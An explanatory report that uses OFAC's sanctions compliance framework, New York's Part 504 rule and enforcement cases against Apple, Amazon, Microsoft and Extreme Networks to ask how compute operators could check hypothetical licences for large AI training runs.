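# OFAC's Framework for Compliance Commitments as a Template for Compute Operators Checking AI Training Licences

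## What are sanctions compliance programs and AI training licences, and why compare them?

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on dealings with particular countries, organizations or people, usually to change their conduct. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers and enforces US sanctions. Private companies do most of the daily work of applying them. Banks in particular check their customers and payments against government lists, stop what the law forbids and report it. A company's sanctions compliance program is the people, written rules, systems and checks it uses to follow sanctions law. In May 2019 OFAC published a short guide to building one, *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*.

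An AI training licence would be official permission to train an AI model using a very large amount of computation. No international licence of this kind exists as of December 2026. Researchers have proposed several versions, some of which would have the companies that rent out AI chips turn away developers who lack a licence. Those companies would then check their customers on behalf of the state, much as banks do now. Banks have done this for decades, so their sanctions compliance programs are an obvious place to look for a template.

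### What US sanctions forbid

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), under which a president who declares a national emergency may restrict transactions with a foreign connection. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a guide for the public, describes several kinds of restriction. Some cover nearly all dealings with a territory, such as Cuba or North Korea. Others cover one sector of a country's economy, such as defense or finance. Companies most often encounter restrictions that apply to a list of names.

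That list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List, which names people and companies, along with some of their ships and aircraft. Americans may not deal with anyone on it, and anyone in the United States who holds a listed person's property must freeze it, which OFAC calls blocking. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, move or use the property. If the law forbids a transaction but no blocked person has an interest in it, the company rejects the transaction without freezing anything. The company must report either step to OFAC within 10 business days and keep the records for 10 years.

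A company cannot meet these duties just by searching the list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a firm counts as blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, even if the firm is not on the list. OFAC adds the stakes together, so two blocked persons with 25 percent each are enough. The list also keeps changing. It had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 and now has nearly 20,000, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

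OFAC may impose civil penalties under strict liability, meaning a company can owe a penalty for a forbidden transaction even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that the transaction was forbidden. As of January 2025, the maximum under IEEPA was $377,700 per violation. The limit rises to twice the value of the transaction where that is more, according to FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, the sanctions chapter of US bank regulators' manual for examiners.

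A recent case shows how much the alternative maximum matters. From November 2023 to June 2025, the Indian company Adani Enterprises bought petroleum gas from a Dubai trader who purported to supply Omani and Iraqi gas. OFAC (2026) concluded that warning signs should have alerted Adani to the gas's Iranian origin. Foreigners break the rules when they cause Americans to break them, and Adani's purchases caused US financial institutions to process 32 dollar payments. Adani agreed to pay $275 million, whereas the fixed maximum for 32 violations would have been about $12 million.

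Taking care does not remove a company's liability, but it can reduce the penalty. OFAC weighs whether the company acted recklessly, what its managers knew and how good its compliance program was. A company that reports itself may also have its base penalty halved. OFAC recommends, but does not require, a formal compliance program with five components (management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training). Strict liability gives companies a strong reason to follow this advice.

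### Why banks do the checking

Sanctions law applies to every kind of business, but banks carry more of the burden because other people's money passes through them. Congress has built on that position for more than a century, a history Steele (2026) traces in *Financial Statecraft*. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president wartime power over payments and transfers of credit through banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as later amended, requires banks to report large cash transactions and suspicious activity and to verify their customers' identities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, financial sanctions became a tool of first resort in US foreign policy. Steele, a former Treasury official, describes the result as a public-private partnership that shifts some of the state's obligations, and some of the profits, to private banks.

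The structure of international payments makes the arrangement effective. The Becker Friedman Institute's brief describes a Belarusian fertilizer exporter who sells to a buyer in Azerbaijan for dollars. Neither side's bank has an account at the US central bank, so one keeps dollars at Citibank and the other at JPMorgan Chase, and the two American banks settle with each other. If the United States sanctions the Belarusian bank, Citibank will probably close its account, and the exporter must find a longer and costlier route or use another currency. Few banks play Citibank's role, and ten of them account for 77 percent of the dollar network's connectivity, on a measure that gives more weight to banks with well-connected partners. A government that can instruct those ten banks can reach most of the world's dollar payments.

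OFAC's penalties reinforced the arrangement. Under President Obama, the office concentrated on major cases against large banks, especially foreign ones, according to researchers in the online journal War on the Rocks. Analysts at the think tank CNAS (2019) counted 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003 and 7 in 2018, while the average penalty rose from about $23,000 to $8.2 million.

Banks that fear such penalties sometimes refuse more business than the law requires. In Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, banks that were under no sanctions also lost dollar and euro connections after the United States and its allies sanctioned other banks there. If compute operators had a similar duty, some would probably turn away lawful customers too.

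### General and specific licences

An OFAC licence permits what OFAC's rules otherwise forbid. A general licence is a public notice that authorizes a type of transaction for everyone who meets its conditions, without an application. OFAC uses general licences for humanitarian work, for example, and for the ordinary service charges that banks take from blocked accounts. A specific licence is a written document that OFAC issues to a named applicant after reviewing the case. It covers a particular transaction or set of transactions, generally for a limited time.

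Banks sometimes have to check a customer's specific licence, much as a compute operator would have to check a training licence. The FFIEC manual advises the bank to verify that the transaction fits the licence's terms, including its dates, and suggests keeping a copy. A bank that doubts the document can look up its case number on OFAC's licensing portal. Most banks do this only occasionally and spend more of their effort screening names, but checking licences would be a compute operator's main task under a licensing regime.

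### Training runs and the companies that own the chips

The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents are very large collections of numbers. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model does well on its training material. The whole computation is called a training run, and its size is usually measured by the total number of operations the chips perform, much as an electricity bill totals kilowatt-hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation as a single calculation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers.

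The number of operations used in training has grown fast. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. When Belfield wrote the paper in 2024, 10^26 operations had become a common threshold for extra government scrutiny. A developer with 25,000 chips, each sustaining 5 × 10^14 operations per second (roughly half the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100), would need about 93 days to reach 10^26.

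Regulators are interested in operations because a developer can estimate them before training starts, while nobody may know what the model can do until training is finished. The number of operations is only a rough proxy for danger, since better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Belfield concedes that significant progress in these methods, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the case for compute-based rules.

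Few AI developers own all the chips they use. Large data centers cost so much to build that many developers rent capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run tens of thousands of AI chips. A compute operator is a company that runs AI chips in data centers and lets others use them. Some developers, including Meta, train on their own chips, so no separate company is involved. Heim and colleagues argue that a firm should not escape the rules by labelling its training as internal use. Applying the rules to internal training closes the legal gap, but it leaves the firm checking itself, which a bank rarely has to do with its largest customers.

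Where a separate operator does exist, it has a record of how much compute is used and the power to stop the work, both of which a regulator lacks. It bills by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into operations. The 93-day run above would appear on the bill as about 56 million chip-hours. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do. They note that a government cannot call back a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud company can cut off access at any moment. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that regulators could forbid operators to supply compute for a run above a threshold until the developer proves that it has the necessary approvals.

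Heim and colleagues judge that compute operators can probably recognize a large training run and count its operations, but cannot examine the code or data without direct access to the customer's material. If legislators copied strict liability from sanctions law, an operator could owe a penalty for something in a run that it had no way to see.

### The training licence assumed throughout

The licence assumed from here on is issued by an international body, or by a national regulator acting for it, and is compulsory for training runs above a set size. It specifies which developer may train, the maximum number of operations, and when and where the run may take place. For example, a licence might allow one company to perform up to 3 × 10^26 operations between March and August at two named data centers. The operator must confirm the licence before releasing the chips and keep confirming it during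 the run. It must stop the run if the total exceeds the maximum, the period ends or the work moves to a site not named in the licence.

This report assumes that such licences exist, though no government or international body issues them. In September 2026, leaders at the United Nations were still calling for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, welcoming their calls but pressing for practical solutions. The assumed terms have precedents in the research literature. Belfield describes a path on which governments first require notice of the largest runs, then risk assessments, and eventually approval in advance, with an International AI Agency monitoring the national systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas of operations and issue time-limited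 licences to the operators of the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds the possibility that several governments would have to sign a licence before it took effect.

Unlike the assumed licence, the two 2025 proposals would build the check into the chip, which would stop without a valid digital signature. That approach needs chips with the right features. A regulator who wanted to start with the chips already in data centers would have to rely on the operators' staff, records and software, which a compliance program is a way of organizing.

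### Forbidden names and permitted activities

The main difference between the two tasks is that a bank checks whether a name is forbidden, while a compute operator would check whether an activity is permitted. Most payments are lawful, so a bank that finds no match on the list, and no other sign of a sanctioned party or place, lets the payment through. OFAC publishes no "safe list" and does not certify that anyone is absent from its lists. By contrast, an operator that found no licence for a training run above the licensing threshold would have to refuse it. Even if the operator found a licence, it would need to check further, because the same developer could be within its licence in June and outside it in September, or within it at one data center and outside it at another. A payment also takes a moment, while a training run lasts for weeks or months and can become unlawful partway through.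 Sanctions compliance sometimes involves checking activities too. In the Adani case, for example, knowing the Dubai trader's name was not enough to tell where the gas came from. But the tools that banks rely on most, the list and the software that searches it, are designed to find names.

Much of a sanctions program, however, has little to do with checking names. Whether a company checks payments or training runs, it needs managers who will turn down revenue, staff who know the rules and auditors who report what they find. The question is therefore which parts of the sanctions model compute operators could copy unchanged and which they would have to redesign.

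## What do the OFAC framework and New York's Part 504 require of a company?

OFAC's framework is 12 pages of advice, and a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. Part 504 is a binding rule of the New York Department of Financial Services, and a bank can break it even if no forbidden payment gets through. The framework covers a whole compliance program, from the conduct of the board to the training of sales staff, while Part 504 concentrates on the systems that search transactions.

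OFAC addresses the framework to every organization subject to US jurisdiction, and to foreign organizations that deal with the United States or use American goods or services. The intended audience therefore already includes a foreign data center that uses American chips. OFAC recommends a "risk-based" program, meaning that a company should put the most effort where it is most likely to break the rules. It therefore lets each company decide how to meet the 22 numbered commitments listed under the five components.

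### Management commitment

OFAC considers support from senior management, which typically includes executives and the board, one of the most important factors in a program's success. Its five commitments for senior managers include reviewing and approving the program and giving the compliance unit enough authority and independence to control the company's sanctions risk. This includes a direct reporting line to senior management and regular meetings. For example, a compliance officer should be able to stop a sale without first persuading the head of sales.

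Senior managers should also give the unit adequate resources. Under OFAC's criteria, the company should have a dedicated sanctions compliance officer, although that person may also hold another senior compliance post, such as export control officer. The staff should know OFAC's rules, understand complex commercial activity well enough to spot problems, and be suitably senior. The company's software and other controls should match the risks it has found.

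The fourth commitment is to promote a "culture of compliance". OFAC suggests judging this by whether employees can report misconduct to senior management without fear of reprisal, whether managers' words and actions discourage violations, and whether the compliance unit can oversee the entire organization, including senior management. Lastly, managers should treat violations and lapses as serious and fix their root causes, with system-wide changes where possible.

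Outsiders can easily verify some of this, such as whether a company has a sanctions officer. Culture is much harder to verify. A company can quickly publish a hotline number, but whether an employee would dare to use it to report a profitable manager is a matter of judgement.

### Risk assessment

Risk assessment has two commitments. The company should assess its sanctions risks as often as those risks warrant, and it should have a method for identifying, analyzing and addressing them. The assessment should cover customers, products, services, suppliers, intermediaries, transactions and locations. The company should update it after any violation or systemic weakness to reflect where further failures might occur.

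OFAC describes two moments when a risk assessment matters most. When a company takes on a customer, it should give the customer a risk rating based on information from the customer and its own research. The rating determines how closely and how often the company reviews that customer afterwards. When a company buys another, it should check for sanctions problems before the deal closes and have its auditors check again afterwards. OFAC notes that mergers and acquisitions had caused numerous difficulties in the years before 2019.

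To help companies with the ratings, OFAC refers them to a matrix attached to its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), which govern its penalties. The matrix sorts a financial institution's circumstances into low, moderate and high risk. A stable, local and well-known customer base counts as low risk, and a large and changing international one as high. A bank that offers no electronic services ranks low, while one that lets customers open accounts and move money online ranks high. A global cloud company would rank high on both measures whatever its customers were computing, so the matrix would do little to help it distinguish between them.

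### Internal controls

Internal controls are the written rules and the systems that carry them out. OFAC wants them to identify forbidden activity, interdict it (stop it before it goes through), escalate it to someone with authority, report it where the law requires and keep records of it. The seven commitments are:

1. Write policies and procedures that fit the company's daily operations and are easy to follow.
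2. Design controls around the results of the risk assessment. If the controls rely on software, choose and calibrate it to suit the company's risks, and test it routinely.
3. Enforce the policies through internal or external audits.
4. Keep the records that sanctions rules require.
5. On learning of a weakness, act at once, using substitute controls until the company has found and repaired the root cause.
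6. Explain the policies to all relevant staff, including those in high-risk areas such as sales and payments, and to outside firms that do compliance work for the company.
7. Appoint people to build the policies into daily operations, consult the business units and confirm that employees understand.

A program should also adjust rapidly when OFAC changes its lists, issues new prohibitions or publishes a general licence. But OFAC sets no deadline for loading a new list into the software, and it does not specify how similar two names must be to trigger an alert or how many staff should review the alerts. Companies have to decide these matters themselves and defend their choices if something goes wrong.

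### Testing, auditing and training

An audit compares the written program with what people actually do. OFAC's framework sets out three commitments on auditing. First, auditors should answer to senior management, be independent of the activities they examine, and have enough authority, skill and resources. Second, the audit should suit the program's sophistication and evaluate the company's risk assessment and controls objectively, whether employees or an outside firm carry it out. Third, as with other weaknesses in controls, the company should act immediately after a bad result and put substitute controls in place until it finds the root cause.

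OFAC's framework sets five commitments on training. The company should give employees adequate instruction, with more tailored training for those in high-risk jobs. The scope of training should fit the company's products, customers and regions, and the frequency should fit its risks. After a bad audit result, the company should train the people concerned or take other corrective action. It should keep training materials easily accessible to all relevant staff. OFAC also expects assessments that hold employees accountable for what they have learned. Where appropriate, training should extend to outsiders such as clients, suppliers and business partners, which for a compute operator would include resellers.

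OFAC gives a minimum frequency only for training, which should happen at least once a year. Risk assessments should be "routine", audits "periodic", and meetings with senior management both "routine" and "periodic". This flexibility lets a small exporter and a global bank use the same document. It also makes it hard for a company to know beforehand whether its program is good enough, because OFAC normally judges a program only after an apparent violation.

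### Ten root causes of past violations

The framework ends with an appendix of root causes that OFAC drew from its public enforcement actions since it published the Enforcement Guidelines:

1. The company had no formal sanctions compliance program.
2. It misinterpreted OFAC's rules or did not realize that they applied to it.
3. Its American staff approved or otherwise helped transactions by foreign offices that Americans could not lawfully carry out.
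4. Foreign buyers re-exported American goods, technology or services to sanctioned people or countries.
5. Foreign companies put payments for sanctioned business through US banks.
6. Screening software had faults, such as an outdated list or no allowance for spellings like "Kuba" and "Soudan".
7. The company did not properly check its customers' ownership, location or dealings.
8. It scattered compliance decisions among offices that applied the program inconsistently.
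9. People used unusual payment or business methods to hide what they were doing.
10. Individual employees, particularly managers, caused or assisted the violations, sometimes despite a full program at the American parent company.

OFAC offers the list as a non-exhaustive aid to companies designing compliance programs, and it has limits as evidence. It mixes program weaknesses, such as faulty software, with types of violation, such as re-exporting American goods. OFAC gives no count of how often each cause appeared. The list also comes entirely from companies that OFAC took action against, so it cannot show how many others had the same weaknesses but faced no action. At least two of the causes, the third and the tenth, involve people inside the company helping the forbidden business, which better screening software alone would not have stopped.

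### How a program affects the penalty

When OFAC finds an apparent violation, it weighs the General Factors in its Enforcement Guidelines to decide how to respond. These include whether the company acted willfully or recklessly (Factor A), what its managers knew or should have known (B), how much the conduct harmed the aims of the sanctions (C), and the company's size, sophistication and record (D). Under Factor C, OFAC considers whether it would probably have licensed the transaction if the company had applied.

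Under Factor E, OFAC considers the existence, nature and adequacy of a company's compliance program at the time of the violation. Factor F covers the company's response, including whether it stopped the conduct immediately, investigated fully and adopted better controls. According to OFAC, a company with an effective five-component program may receive a lower penalty under Factor E, and a further reduction under Factor F if the program leads it to correct the problem. OFAC has frequently treated the absence of a program as an aggravating factor.

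OFAC can close a case without a fine by taking no action, sending a cautionary letter or issuing a formal finding of violation. In a cautionary letter, OFAC may criticize a company's compliance practices even when it lacks the evidence to conclude that a violation occurred. If OFAC decides to impose a fine, it first sets a base amount by answering two yes-or-no questions.

The first is whether the case is "egregious", meaning that the violation is particularly serious and calls for a strong response. OFAC's director or deputy director decides this, giving most weight to Factors A and B and substantial weight to C and D. Under the 2019 framework, OFAC may also consider an effective compliance program (Factor E) in appropriate cases.

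The other question is whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. To qualify, it must tell OFAC on its own initiative, before or at the same time as any government agency discovers the violation or a substantially similar one, and follow up with a full account. If a bank blocks the company's payment and reports this to OFAC, as it must, the company's own notice no longer counts as voluntary, even if the company did not know about the report.

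If a cloud company sells $1 million of computing time to a firm owned by a blocked person, and OFAC treats the sale as one violation of sanctions under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty is $2 million. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or $377,700, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the fixed figure, which did not rise in 2026. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data used in the annual adjustment.

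The Guidelines give these base amounts for the $1 million sale:

| | Company disclosed voluntarily | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | $188,850 (half the transaction value, up to this cap) | $377,700 (the schedule amount) |
| **Egregious** | $1,000,000 (half the maximum) | $2,000,000 (the maximum) |

The "schedule amount" comes from a scale that rises with the size of the transaction. For transactions of $200,000 or more, it equals the IEEPA maximum, and OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) made it track that maximum automatically. However, a separate cap limits the base amount to $377,700 in non-egregious cases.

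One company's base penalty for this same sale could be more than ten times another's. Suppose the first company has no program, its managers ignored warnings that the buyer was blocked, and OFAC heard about the sale from a bank. Its base penalty is probably $2 million. The second has a good program, but a clerk misread an ownership record. Its auditors found the mistake, and the company told OFAC before anyone else did. Its base penalty is probably $188,850.

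The program accounts for only part of that gap. Disclosure by itself halves the base amount in either row. Moving from "egregious" to "not egregious" cuts it by 81 percent in either column, and that label depends mainly on recklessness and knowledge. A company that had no program but made an honest mistake might still avoid the "egregious" label. The program's contribution is partly indirect, because a company can disclose only the violations it finds, and auditors and trained staff help it find them.

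OFAC then adjusts the base amount. A first violation generally earns a reduction of up to 25 percent, which would bring the second company's penalty down to about $141,600. Substantial cooperation without voluntary disclosure generally earns a reduction of 25 to 40 percent. The Guidelines give no percentage for a compliance program, so a company cannot calculate in advance what its program will save. A program could even hurt the company if managers ignore it, because a software alert that a manager dismissed is good evidence that the manager had reason to know.

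For large sales, the penalty depends mostly on whether OFAC considers the violation "egregious". The 93-day training run in the previous section used about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost about $112 million to rent at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If OFAC treated the rental as one egregious violation, the maximum penalty would be about $223 million. Otherwise, the base penalty would be at most $377,700, or about a third of one percent of the rental. Counting each of four monthly invoices as a violation would raise that to only about $1.5 million. A regulator that copied the Guidelines for AI training could therefore penalize reckless operators severely but would have almost no penalty for careless ones.

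OFAC also uses the framework in settlements. When it settles a case, it decides which elements the company must build into its program and may write them into the agreement, where they become obligations. Several of the framework's commitments are already worded like contract terms, beginning "The organization commits to".

### What has changed since 2019

OFAC has supplemented the framework but not replaced it. Its 2021 compliance guidance for the virtual currency industry applies the same five components. OFAC has also changed some of the rules that a program must follow. In March 2025, it finalized an extension of the record-keeping period from five years to ten, to match the time limit for bringing certain sanctions cases, according to Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025). A company that followed the fourth commitment under internal controls therefore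 had to keep its files twice as long, although the framework's wording stayed the same.

In September 2026, OFAC combined its enforcement procedures into the Sanctions Penalties Regulations, which will let it delete more than 100 subparts from older rules, according to the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 24, 2026* (2026). The penalty amounts and the Enforcement Guidelines did not change, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a comparison the blog had the AI model Claude write.

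A more important change may come from the rules on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, regulates the companies that issue stablecoins and requires them to keep effective sanctions compliance programs. In April 2026, OFAC and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the Bank Secrecy Act, proposed a rule to carry out that requirement (FinCEN and OFAC 2026). The rule would be the first time OFAC imposed a binding duty on a specific category of Americans to maintain such a program, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department proposes rule to implement GENIUS Act's anti money laundering* (2026).

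The proposed duty has the same five components, which the Treasury took from the 2019 framework and the 2021 guidance. It would take effect 12 months after the Treasury issues a final rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC propose AML CFT sanctions framework for payment stablecoin issuers*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, left sanctions to a later rulemaking with the Treasury when it finalized its main stablecoin rule in October 2026, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

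The stablecoin proposal is a useful precedent for compute operators because it shows that a government can make the five components of a guidance document compulsory for one industry. It leaves open the harder question of how detailed the compulsory version should be, which New York faced with banks a decade earlier.

### Section 504.3: monitoring and filtering

Part 504 has been in force since January 2017. Its main provision, section 504.3, requires each regulated bank or money transmitter to maintain two programs, which may be manual or automated but must be "reasonably designed" for their purpose. DFS lists the features each program must have "to the extent applicable", which leaves some room for judgement. A bank does not violate the rule merely because it misses one bad payment. The legal site Justia reproduces the section as it stood in March 2024.

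The transaction monitoring program looks at transactions after the bank has carried them out. Its targets are money laundering and other suspicious activity that the bank must report under the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank searches for them with "detection scenarios", which are patterns with set thresholds. For example, a scenario might flag any account that receives several cash deposits in a week, each just below the amount that triggers a report. DFS requires the bank to:

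- base the program on its risk assessment, and match it to its products and customers
- update the program as laws, warnings and other relevant information change
- document its current scenarios, along with the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them
- keep analyzing whether the scenarios and thresholds remain relevant
- set out how staff will investigate alerts, who decides which ones lead to a report, and how staff record the decision
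- test the whole program, from the data going in to the alerts coming out, both before and after introducing it

The filtering program has to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits. It must be based on the bank's risk assessment and use technology, processes or tools that match names and accounts. The bank must test the program from end to end before and after introducing it, including whether the matching logic works and whether the sanctions list and threshold settings fit the bank's risks. It must also keep analyzing the tools' performance and document their design and purpose. Thresholds matter because a filter that requires an exact match will miss a misspelled name, while a very loose one will produce more false alarms than staff can handle.

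Section 504.3 requires a bank to monitor transactions for money laundering and filter them for sanctions. It does not require the bank to review completed payments for sanctions violations, although suspicious-activity monitoring may find some. This division works reasonably well for payments, but an operator checking a licence would need both filtering and monitoring for the same customer, because a training run can become unlawful partway through.

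### Data, governance and known defects

Section 504.3(c) applies to both programs, and three of its eight requirements concern data. A bank must identify every source that contains relevant data, check that the data are accurate and complete, and make sure nothing is lost or altered on the way into automated systems. If a branch's payment system leaves out the recipient's country when it passes records to the filter, the filter can miss a payment to Iran even when it works perfectly.

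The bank must also have governance policies for defining, managing, controlling, reporting and auditing any change to the two programs. Without them, a manager could raise a threshold to reduce the number of alerts, and nobody else might notice. The bank must have a process for choosing outside vendors, fund the programs well enough to comply, employ qualified staff or consultants, and periodically train everyone involved.

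Section 504.3(d) requires a bank that identifies an area, system or process needing material improvement, updating or redesign to document the problem and the repairs it has planned or begun. The superintendent, who heads DFS, may inspect the documents. In its framework, OFAC also urges companies to act quickly on weaknesses, but it does not ask them to keep records of those weaknesses for the regulator.

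The duty to document defects begins only when a bank has identified one, so a bank that avoids looking has nothing to document. The compulsory testing in the two programs reduces the temptation not to look, as does the yearly certification under section 504.4, in which directors or senior officers must state that the program complies.

This table sets some of OFAC's advice beside the New York rule:

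| Subject | OFAC framework (advice) | Section 504.3 (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of checks | Identify and stop forbidden activity | Filter to stop forbidden transactions; monitor after execution |
| Software | Choose and calibrate it to suit the company's risks; test routinely | Test from end to end, before and after introduction |
| Thresholds | No specific advice | Review continually; document those used in monitoring |
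| Data feeding the systems | No specific advice | Identify all sources, validate the data and check transfers |
| Known weaknesses | Act immediately and use substitute controls | Document the problem and the repairs for inspection |
| Training | At least once a year, with assessments | Periodic |
| Auditors | Independent of the work they audit and accountable to senior management | Audit changes to the programs; no rule on independence |
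| Staff who report misconduct | Should be able to do so without fear of reprisal | No rule |

New York's rule is more specific than OFAC's framework about systems. An examiner can ask a bank for its list of data sources, its test results and its reasons for choosing a threshold, and each request has a definite answer. OFAC's framework says more about the people running those systems, including who reports to whom, whether auditors are independent and whether staff can raise concerns safely. Both matter, because a senior manager can overrule a well-documented filter to keep a customer, and even an honest manager cannot stop a transaction that was never screened.

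DFS can also act on a poor compliance program itself, while a company with such a program can go for years without hearing from OFAC if no violation comes to light. For payments, OFAC's approach has the advantage of leaving careful small firms alone. A regulator of AI training might have less reason to wait, because the developer could already have the finished model by the time an unlicensed run came to light.

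## How have sanctions programs failed at banks and technology companies?

No compute operator has yet had to check a training licence, so the nearest evidence comes from similar companies that have had to apply sanctions. OFAC has settled with four of them since 2019. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft sell online worldwide, and Amazon and Microsoft also rent out AI chips. Extreme Networks, a smaller company, sells networking equipment and cloud subscriptions. All four were already screening customers or orders when the violations happened, and OFAC treated each company's disclosure as voluntary.

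| Company | Settled | Amount paid | Legal maximum | Period of the violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | November 2019 | $466,912 | $74.3 million | February 2015 to May 2017 |
| Amazon | July 2020 | $134,523 | $1.04 billion | November 2011 to October 2018 |
| Microsoft | April 2023 | $2,980,266 | $404.6 million | July 2012 to April 2019 |
| Extreme Networks | October 2026 | $1,529,685 | $3.4 million | September 2018 to March 2022 |

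OFAC judged only the Extreme Networks case "egregious", which is the main reason the company's settlement came to 45 percent of the legal maximum while the other three paid less than 1 percent.

### Names and places that the software missed

In February 2015, OFAC put SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, on the SDN List as a significant narcotics trafficker. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day but missed SIS because its tool did not match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. (The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".) According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple also had on file the street address that OFAC had published for SIS and the full name of its majority owner, whom OFAC had listed that day too. Apple did not screen the owner's name because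 it had recorded him as an "account administrator" and screened only "developers".

Someone incorporated a second software company a few days after the listing, and in April Apple transferred some of the SIS apps to it. In September, SIS transferred the rest to a third company, whose owner took over the SIS account and entered his own bank details. No Apple employee reviewed these changes, and Apple did no further screening. When an improved screening tool flagged SIS in February 2017, Apple stopped paying the third company immediately but kept paying the second for months. A licensed developer's cloud account could pass to another company in the same way during a training run, and an operator that checked the name only at sign-up would not notice.

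Amazon's screening software failed on addresses as well as names. OFAC (2020) found that it let through orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea and "Krimea" is a common variant spelling. It also let through orders for delivery to Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred cases, it failed to flag correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the SDN List. OFAC's broader explanation was that the software did not fully analyze the customer and order data Amazon already had.

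The forbidden orders were worth only about $269,000 over seven years, at a company that handles billions of transactions a year. That is a very low failure rate for a retailer. A compute operator would have far less room for error, because a single miss could allow an entire unlicensed training run.

Amazon also lost the protection of a licence for some transactions because it reported them late. After the United States imposed sanctions on Crimea, OFAC issued a general licence that let companies wind down their business there until 1 February 2015. One condition was that they report the transactions within 10 days of finishing. Amazon reported 245 transactions on time and another 362 long after the deadline, so those 362 became apparent violations even though the licence would otherwise have permitted them. Training licences would probably come with reporting conditions too. An operator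 would need to know whether a missed report only exposes the developer to a fine or makes the rest of the run unlawful.

Online companies have continued to fail to block customers in sanctioned places. TradeStation, a Florida brokerage, agreed to pay $1.11 million over 481 apparent violations involving customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). ShapeShift, a digital-asset exchange, settled for $750,000 in September 2025 after serving users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). The settlement came almost seven years after ShapeShift's last violation and four years after it had stopped operating, and a penalty that late would do little about an unlicensed AI model.

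### Customers hidden behind middlemen

Microsoft sold much of its software in Russia through partner firms. Its Russian subsidiary helped the partners find customers and negotiate bulk deals. Each partner signed the final contract and collected the money, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the partner. OFAC (2023) found that in some sales programs Microsoft lacked complete or accurate information about the end customers. Microsoft still served those customers, whose computers contacted its servers to download software, activate licences and verify product keys. A compute operator that sells through resellers would be in the same position, running jobs for customers known only to the reseller.

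Even when Microsoft knew the end customer, its screening had gaps. It did not combine the addresses, names and tax numbers held in different databases. It missed unlisted companies owned by listed persons. It also missed names written in Russian or Chinese script, although many customers ordered in their own language. When OFAC added names to the list, Microsoft was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers. More than 100 blocked persons or companies benefited from the sales. Together with sales to customers in sanctioned places, these sales were worth about $12.1 million.

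Some Microsoft employees in Russia deliberately worked around the company's sanctions controls. After OFAC listed the Russian construction company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening led it to reject a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary as a customer. Employees then arranged the orders under a pseudonym, which passed the screening. Better matching software would not have helped much, because the people entering the data were trying to avoid a match.

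Microsoft discovered the violations in a review of past sales that it started itself. It then had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read the correspondence, disciplined or dismissed the employees involved, and reduced the number of its Russian resellers. It also began screening its customer data continuously instead of only at the time of a transaction. Continuous screening would also suit a long training run better.

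Compliance staff at Extreme Networks approved orders for a blocked end user despite having the relevant evidence. Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2018, Extreme's Russian subsidiary bought a set of customer contracts, one of which named MMZA, a Moscow arms manufacturer, as the end user. MMZA was not on OFAC's list, but it was blocked under the 50 Percent Rule because a listed state company, Almaz-Antey, owned most of it. Extreme's US-led compliance team reviewed the purchase but did not do enough research to discover this.

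The Russian subsidiary then placed nine more orders for MMZA, naming a different factory on each. The compliance team reviewed every order under a policy that covered all dealings with Russia. On seven of the nine, the delivery details included MMZA's email addresses or its Moscow office address. The team twice asked the distributor for the end user's website, and both times the distributor sent MMZA's. When the team raised concerns about MMZA's apparent military ties, the distributor said its earlier answers were a mistake, sent a different website and suggested filing an end-user statement, a declaration of who will use the goods. Extreme accepted this and approved the orders.

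A training licence could be misused in much the same way. If an engineer begins to doubt who is using the chips and the customer then produces a valid-looking licence, the operator has an easy reason to stop asking.

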